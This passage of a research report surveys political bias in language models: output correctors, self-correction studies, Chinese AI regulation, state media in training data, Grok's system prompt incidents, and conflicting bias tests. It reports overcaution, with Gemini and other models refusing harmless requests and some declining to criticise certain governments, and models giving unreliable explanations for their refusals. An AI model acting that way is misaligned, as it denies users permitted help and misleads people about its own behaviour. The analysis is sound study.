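Nobody seems to have measured i for political or cultural bias, but Azmat and colleagues provide data on how often correctors have a chance to add such bias. They gave the correctors answers that people had already labelled harmful or harmless. Aligner and the ethical corrector return only text, so they counted an answer as rewritten if its word overlap with the original fell below a threshold. They also tested their own corrector, which rewrites only the answers it classifies as harmful.

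The table shows the share of harmless answers that each corrector rewrote or flagged, calculated from the paper's figures for precision, recall and accuracy. The ranges reflect three ways of measuring overlap.

| Corrector | XSTest | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner (7B) | 16–22% | 23–31% | 48–59% |
| Ethical corrector, without its inspector | 97–99% | almost 100% | 97–98% |
| Corrector that classifies first | 2% | 8% | 24% |

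Rewriting an answer does not necessarily add bias, and this measure would miss a corrector that adds bias by changing one word. Still, a corrector that rewrites nearly everything has many more opportunities to impose its values. Aligner was first trained to copy answers, which may have helped it leave more of them unchanged, but it still rewrote about half of the harmless answers on SafeRLHF.

Classifying answers first could make a large difference. On BeaverTails, the third corrector flagged 67% of harmful answers and 8% of harmless ones. If it detected bias equally well, and its rewrites had the same c and i as in the example, the overall rates would be about 0.47 and 0.004. The corrector's own level would fall from 6.7% to 0.9%, so correction would help the model that started at 5%, reducing its rate to about 3%. The assumption about detection is doubtful, because bias is often harder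 to recognise than harm.

### Models that correct themselves

A separate corrector would be unnecessary if models could remove their own bias. In early work at Anthropic, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They instructed models to avoid stereotypes and discrimination, and in one version also asked them to reason about how to do so before answering. Models began to follow such instructions at about 22 billion parameters, and they generally improved with size and more RLHF. The models received the instruction in advance and did not revise a finished answer, so the method is closer to a system prompt than to a corrector.

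Ji and colleagues compared Aligner-7B with two methods in which the upstream model revises its own answer. One used prompts from Constitutional AI without training, and the other asked the model to criticise its answer and then improve it. The table shows the harmlessness scores.

| Upstream model | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +9.7% | +15.3% | +26.9% |
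| Alpaca2-7B | +24.1% | +14.4% | +58.9% |
| Beaver-7B | +7.7% | −11.6% | +9.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +27.4% | +11.1% | +19.5% |

Aligner, the separate corrector, did best with three of the four models. Self-critique made Beaver-7B more harmful, but it improved GPT-4's helpfulness more than Aligner did (+26.6% versus +17.5%). These scores have the same limitations as the others, including the use of GPT-4 as a judge.

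Self-correction can fail partly because models overrate their own work. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured this tendency in six models on translation, constrained writing and mathematics. Repeated self-refinement made the text more fluent but also strengthened the models' bias towards their own output. Larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced this bias. It is different from political slant, but it could keep a slant from being corrected, because a model that overrates its own one-sided answer is less likely to revise it.

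Later research has tested self-correction and reasoning on social stereotypes directly. In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) found that a model with only 3.8 billion weights could correct itself well after suitable safety training. Models of every size did badly when the instructions were unethical, so self-correction depends on the values of whoever writes the prompt. In *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?*, Wu, Nian and colleagues (2025) found that stereotyped steps in models' written reasoning on BBQ often accompanied wrong answers. Giving a model more time to think may therefore not remove a stereotype already in its reasoning.

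### Overcorrection

Sometimes an attempt to remove one bias creates another. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after it produced inaccurate and offensive results. According to Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce only one ethnicity, but the tuning did not make exceptions for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. It also says the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

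Google tuned Gemini itself rather than adding a separate corrector, but a separate corrector could cause the same problem. A test that used only open-ended requests would have measured how well the tuning fixed the original bias (c). To find the bias the tuning added (i), Google also needed to test requests specific enough to have a right answer.

Ganguli and colleagues had models make decisions about law students whose descriptions differed only in race. Without special instructions, their largest model discriminated against Black students by 3 percentage points. With the instruction and the reasoning step, it discriminated in their favour by 7 points. The intervention reversed the bias and more than doubled its size. The instruction had asked the model not to consider race, though some people might defend the second result as a remedy for past discrimination.

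More correction can also make answers worse. As Lou and colleagues let their corrector revise more sentences, harmlessness generally kept rising, but helpfulness began to fall after a certain number of rounds. They attribute the fall to wordy answers. An operator who measured only harmlessness would keep increasing the amount of correction.

### What a decisive test would need

To find out whether correctors reduce bias or replace it with their own, researchers would need to apply correctors that differ only in their training data to the same upstream models. Ngweta and colleagues came close when they built their ethical, factuality and helpful correctors on the same small model with the same settings, then applied each to answers from Llama-2-70B. The ethical and factuality correctors mainly raised the scores for their own criteria, while the helpful one raised all three. This suggests that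 the training data determine the direction of the corrections, but none of the three datasets was designed to favour a political side. Ji and colleagues also trained correctors on several datasets, but compared each with other alignment methods instead of with the other correctors.

In a direct test, three teams could correct the same answers to one set of questions, with one team on the political left, one on the right and one aiming for balance. Researchers would train a corrector on each team's corrections, using the same base model, number of examples and training settings. They would also train a fourth corrector only to copy, to measure how much the answers change without any corrections to learn from. Repeating each training run several times would help separate the effect of the data from chance.

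The upstream models should include some that lean left, some that lean right and some with very little slant. Without the last group, the test could show that a corrector fixes bias but would reveal little about whether it adds any. The questions should also cover topics missing from the training data, because Graham and colleagues found that a slant learned from economics can spread to other subjects.

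Raters with different political views would then judge every original answer and its revision separately, without knowing which was which. They would label the direction of any slant, so that left and right slants could not cancel out. The researchers could calculate c and i from these labels. BBQ and similar tests would add questions with known answers. Separate ratings of accuracy and helpfulness would show whether a corrector avoids bias by saying very little.

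The test would need far more than 50 questions per topic. If a corrector adds bias to 5% of unbiased answers, a sample of 50 unbiased answers has an 8% chance of containing no examples. Estimating the 5% rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,800 unbiased answers.

If all three politically trained correctors reduced slant in both directions and rarely added any, correctors would seem to reduce bias regardless of who wrote the corrections. If the left-leaning and right-leaning correctors moved the same answers in opposite directions, they would be replacing one bias with another. The result could also be mixed, with every corrector removing crude stereotypes but adding its team's position on disputed policies. Repeating the test with correctors built on a different base model would show whether some of the slant comes from the base model, as Christian and colleagues found for reward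 models.

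## Chatbots steered by governments and companies, and tests of their slant

Researchers who train their own correctors know exactly how those correctors differ, but outsiders who study ChatGPT or DeepSeek seldom know this about the underlying models. They do sometimes know what a government or an owner wanted, because the Chinese and US governments have published their demands and Elon Musk has announced his for Grok.

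### China's rules and what they changed

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to any generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. It also requires measures against discrimination by race, sex, faith and other characteristics. The government says the measures are meant to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations.

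The rules also require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had done so, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets numerical requirements for these duties. The table lists some of its requirements and reference methods.

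| Step | What the standard describes |
|---|---|
| Choosing data | reject a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Training | fine-tune on safety data and retest after each update |
| Checking answers | at least 90% free of 31 listed risks |
| General test questions | at least 2,000, updated monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | at least 500 |
| Questions the model must not refuse | at least 500 |
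| Keyword library | at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly |

Eight of the 31 risks come under core socialist values. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate content in services such as medical advice.

The questions that a model must not refuse prevent a company from passing the refusal test with a chatbot that declines to discuss politics at all. These questions have to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs. The answers must also avoid the 31 risks, so the chatbot has to talk about the political system without harming the nation's image.

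In practice, the regulator may ask for much more. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 report that the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts for the model to refuse. About half of the prompts to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu did help to draft this standard.

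*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026) compared answers to 145 political questions and found that models from China refused far more often than foreign ones and gave shorter, less accurate answers. CEIAS puts the refusal rates at 30–60% for the Chinese models and 0–3% for the Western ones. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot fully explain it. Because the study compared finished models, it does not show whether filtered data, fine-tuning or keyword blocking produced the refusals.

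Critics object that the rules treat protection and censorship as the same thing. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a related draft standard, notes that the draft defines safety to include both people's physical safety and the removal of criticism of Communist Party rule.

### State media in other developers' training data

Chinese state media can also influence models whose developers never had to follow these rules. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long runs of words matching state media. They compared it with 530,694 newspaper articles that the government had scripted and 198,872 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

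About 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the matching share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still train on most of the material.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers gave five of the companies' models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

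To measure the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model, on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on similar subjects had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

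The researchers then looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking each question in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% on questions unrelated to China. When a model judged the answers instead, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Across 37 countries, models also tended to portray a government more favourably in its own language if the country had little press freedom.

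A more innocent explanation for the language comparison is that people who write in Chinese may simply view China more favourably than people who write in English. The Llama experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because scripted articles had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. But Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese beforehand, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive alone.

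For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and researchers from NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, asked popular chatbots about 30 recent false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but one that rejects a government's latest false story might still describe that government more warmly in that country's language.

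### Grok and its owner's aims

Musk has promoted Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to "woke" chatbots. Ball and Hackemann report that he promised to fix its answers on subjects including birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders. He says his reason is accuracy, but his critics say he is replacing one slant with his own.

In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts. Ball and Hackemann interpret the episode as deliberate promotion of Musk's agenda. Outsiders could see the effect of the change but not who had approved it. Whatever the intention, the result was clumsy, because an instruction about one subject affected conversations about others.

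Two months later, the published prompt included an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI removed the line and apologised, blaming instructions that had made Grok echo the tone and views of the posts it replied to. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* puts more of the blame on xAI for neglecting safety guidelines while users provoked the chatbot. Nobody at xAI had asked Grok to praise Hitler, but a system prompt is so easy to change that a company can release a new one before discovering its side effects.

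By 2026, Grok agreed with Musk on only some subjects. In a test by the Washington Post, it gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, as Musk does, but left-leaning ones on many other topics. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their answers, and that someone at xAI then intervened on particular topics. This explanation would fit the evidence that later training only partly removes what a base model has learned, though the test cannot confirm it.

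### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and serve as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The stated reason is that ideology, especially diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), makes models less accurate. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the US Founding Fathers.

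The order does not prescribe a training method. A company can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. Its model may still express a political judgment if the user asks for one. The memorandum that followed in December 2025 directed agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. It also calls for basic documentation from sellers and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

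These rules are much weaker than China's. A company that dislikes them can give up government sales and keep its chatbot as it is, whereas a Chinese provider cannot launch without registering. A company could also write a separate system prompt for government users and leave the public version unchanged.

The order has had little visible effect on public chatbots. When the Washington Post tested six of them 11 months later, most still gave mainly left-leaning arguments. The government has since turned to consumer products. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement addressing the concern that companies secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions (Calvert, 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). Calvert calls this premise speculative and considers chatbots' refusal to criticise repressive governments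 a better-documented problem.

Ball and Hackemann count the administration's pressure on companies to drop DEI instructions as political interference. Supporters of that pressure would probably answer that removing a slant is different from adding one.

### Two tests with opposite verdicts

In a test published in June 2026, the Washington Post asked chatbots questions that researchers had designed about divisive issues. It limited each answer to 30 words and turned personalisation off. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. The table shows the results as reported by Schorr (2026) in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

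| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Even Arya, which Gab says it built on conservative principles, leaned left. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, which would mean Grok gave 12 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones, a difference too small to show a general lean. Schorr describes Grok and Gemini as the most balanced models, but Gemini usually gave both sides, while Grok took one side in 73% of its answers, sometimes the left and sometimes the right.

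The second test produced the headline of a Chalmers University of Technology press release about Sweden's parliamentary election, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 97 policy proposals from online guides that match Swedish voters with parties and added 10 of their own. They combined each proposal with each of 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and policy briefs. They wrote every prompt in three versions, one neutral, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea, for a total of 148,302 prompts across six models.

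Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text on a five-point scale from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it, or as a refusal. The researchers converted the labels to numbers from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each proposal. For example, Grok's texts about introducing a third legal gender included 11 wholly for it, 1 mostly for it, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against it and 20 wholly against it:

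position = (11 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 25 × 0 − 17 × 1 − 20 × 2) ÷ 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. The next table shows some of the proposals on which Grok differed most from them under a neutral prompt.

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
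| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

Grok was consistently more conservative than the others on these subjects. The team also compared each model with the eight parties in Sweden's parliament by averaging the distance between their positions. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, though Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model.

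The Swedish test measures differences between models better than it measures each model's political position. On average, the other five models supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions. This is probably because the prompts invited agreement. One example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and no model mostly opposed any proposal when the prompt was neutral. A model that tends to agree with both left-wing and right-wing proposals will end up near the middle.

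The distance to the parties has a similar problem. The voter guides gave every party a position of −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no neutral option. A model that scored 0 on every proposal would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party with the mildest positions. All the distances in the study fall within that range. This may partly explain why GPT, which gave mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, looked close to the Social Democrats.

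### Why the verdicts differed

Both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, so a change of version probably does not explain why their results differed between the tests. DeepSeek gave only left-leaning arguments on 70% of the questions in the American test, but was classed as centrist in the Swedish one.

One difference is the task. A model with 30 words to answer a question about the death penalty has little room for both sides, and an answer that gives only one argument counts as one-sided. The Swedish models could write several hundred words, and the task often specified the kind of text. A speech for a proposal will contain different arguments from an analysis of it, whatever the model's own lean.

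The same opinions can also look left-wing in one country and moderate in another. In the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 backed a single public health insurer, which is a left-wing position in the United States. Sweden already has publicly funded healthcare, so a similar answer there would be weak evidence of party preference. Bruinsma and colleagues report that a similar test in the United States placed every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

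The tests also used different reference points. The Washington Post counted an answer as balanced if it presented both sides. The Swedish team compared models with political parties, so a model could end up near the middle if its one-sided answers cancelled out. Using public opinion as the reference point would give yet another result. The Decoder notes that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. It also warns that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus.

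In the Swedish results, DeepSeek's positions were about as similar to the other models' as Claude's or Gemini's were. Chinese controls seem to affect subjects that matter far more to the Chinese government than Swedish taxes or schools do, so a test about another country's domestic politics would probably miss them.

### How chatbots treat leaders and governments

Tests for left-right slant also miss differences in how chatbots treat governments. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked 10 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI for flyers and poems that criticised leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions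 on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

The researchers sent their requests from Australia to servers mostly in the United States, so the difference appeared even for users whom the restrictive laws did not cover. However, when the models gave opinions, they were more likely to say that people should support governments that permit free speech. They were also more likely to advise against protests in restrictive countries, often because of the danger to protesters. That advice could protect people in those countries, but the danger there is a poor reason to refuse to write a flyer for someone in Sydney.

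The Board used a small number of prompts and does not draw conclusions about particular models. Its results still show why a model's score on domestic politics cannot be used to judge its behaviour elsewhere.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

Most of these tests send questions directly to a model through a programming interface, but public chatbots add system prompts, search tools and often a memory of earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, tested the effect of memory in the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections. For the study, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that submitted each question through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

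Because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, the repetition let the researchers compare the effect of memory with the ordinary variation between two answers without it. Two models from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). Neither model was told whether memory was on.

Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. On the seven-point scale, an answer with memory and one without it differed by about 0.1 points more than two answers without it. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone were much the same. When people asked ChatGPT for voting advice, the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers.

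The effect is small, and the analysis is preliminary. The analysis may understate personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. But it reveals a slant that ordinary tests cannot find, because the average over all users can look neutral if Democrats get slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans get slightly more Republican ones.

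### What the companies' own tests add

Anthropic and OpenAI also measure political bias in their models. Anthropic's test asks models for help with opposite sides of the same issue. According to Fortune (2026), the company reports a score of 94% for Claude. In the 2025 results, Grok 4 scored 96%, slightly more than any Claude model. This is consistent with the Swedish findings about Grok 4's successor, which showed a lean when the prompt did not name a side. When Bruinsma and colleagues told the models which side to take, Grok followed the instruction in 93% of texts supporting a proposal and 97% of texts opposing it.

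OpenAI's 2025 test uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wordings that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It checks the answers for five faults: expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, inflaming the user's views, dismissing them, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

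OpenAI's estimate seems hard to reconcile with the Washington Post's later finding that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers were one-sided. The results differ partly because most ChatGPT conversations are not about politics. But even if only one answer in 20 were political, OpenAI's estimate would mean that at most 0.2% of political answers were biased. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the questions and what each test counted as bias. The Washington Post chose divisive questions and counted any answer that gave arguments from only one side, while ordinary users often ask for facts or for help with a text.

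Companies can run the same test before and after each training step, which outsiders usually cannot do. Published scores for finished models do little to help outsiders find the source of a slant. Companies also choose the questions and the standard, and Anthropic used one of its own models to grade the answers.

### Why outside tests seldom identify the cause

Outside tests can show that a chatbot treats matching requests differently and how easily an instruction overrides its slant. Researchers can also use them to compare models, languages or countries, and can repeat them to detect sudden changes.

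The cause is much harder to find, because testers see only the chatbot's answer, and different training steps can produce the same answer. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a flyer against Thailand's king. It may have learned from its training documents that such criticism is illegal. Raters may have preferred refusals because they worried about the user's safety, or the company may have told the model to respect local laws. A separate filter could also have blocked the flyer after the model wrote it.

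Asking a chatbot why it refused does little to explain the refusal. When Gemini 3 Pro refused such a request, its reply cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. Other models replied that they had a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Trump or King Charles. The Oversight Board concludes that such explanations are unreliable and that it cannot identify the cause from its own results.

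Some evidence can narrow down the cause of a chatbot's slant. If its answers change overnight without a new model, the likely cause is a change to the system prompt or a filter, and a published prompt may confirm it, as with Grok in July 2025. If the app and the programming interface give different answers, the cause may be something the company added to the app. Researchers can run an open model on their own computers, without the company's filters, and check whether the refusals persist. If the developer has also released the base model, researchers can test whether the slant was there before alignment.

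Waight and colleagues combined a search of public training data, memorisation tests and a training experiment. This makes a stronger case than comparing answers alone, but it took six studies and still did not show how the commercial models were trained.

A corrector would add another hidden step. Users and testers would see only the revised answer, so they could not tell whether a slant came from the corrector or the upstream model. An operator could prevent outsiders from comparing the original and revised answers by keeping the upstream model private.
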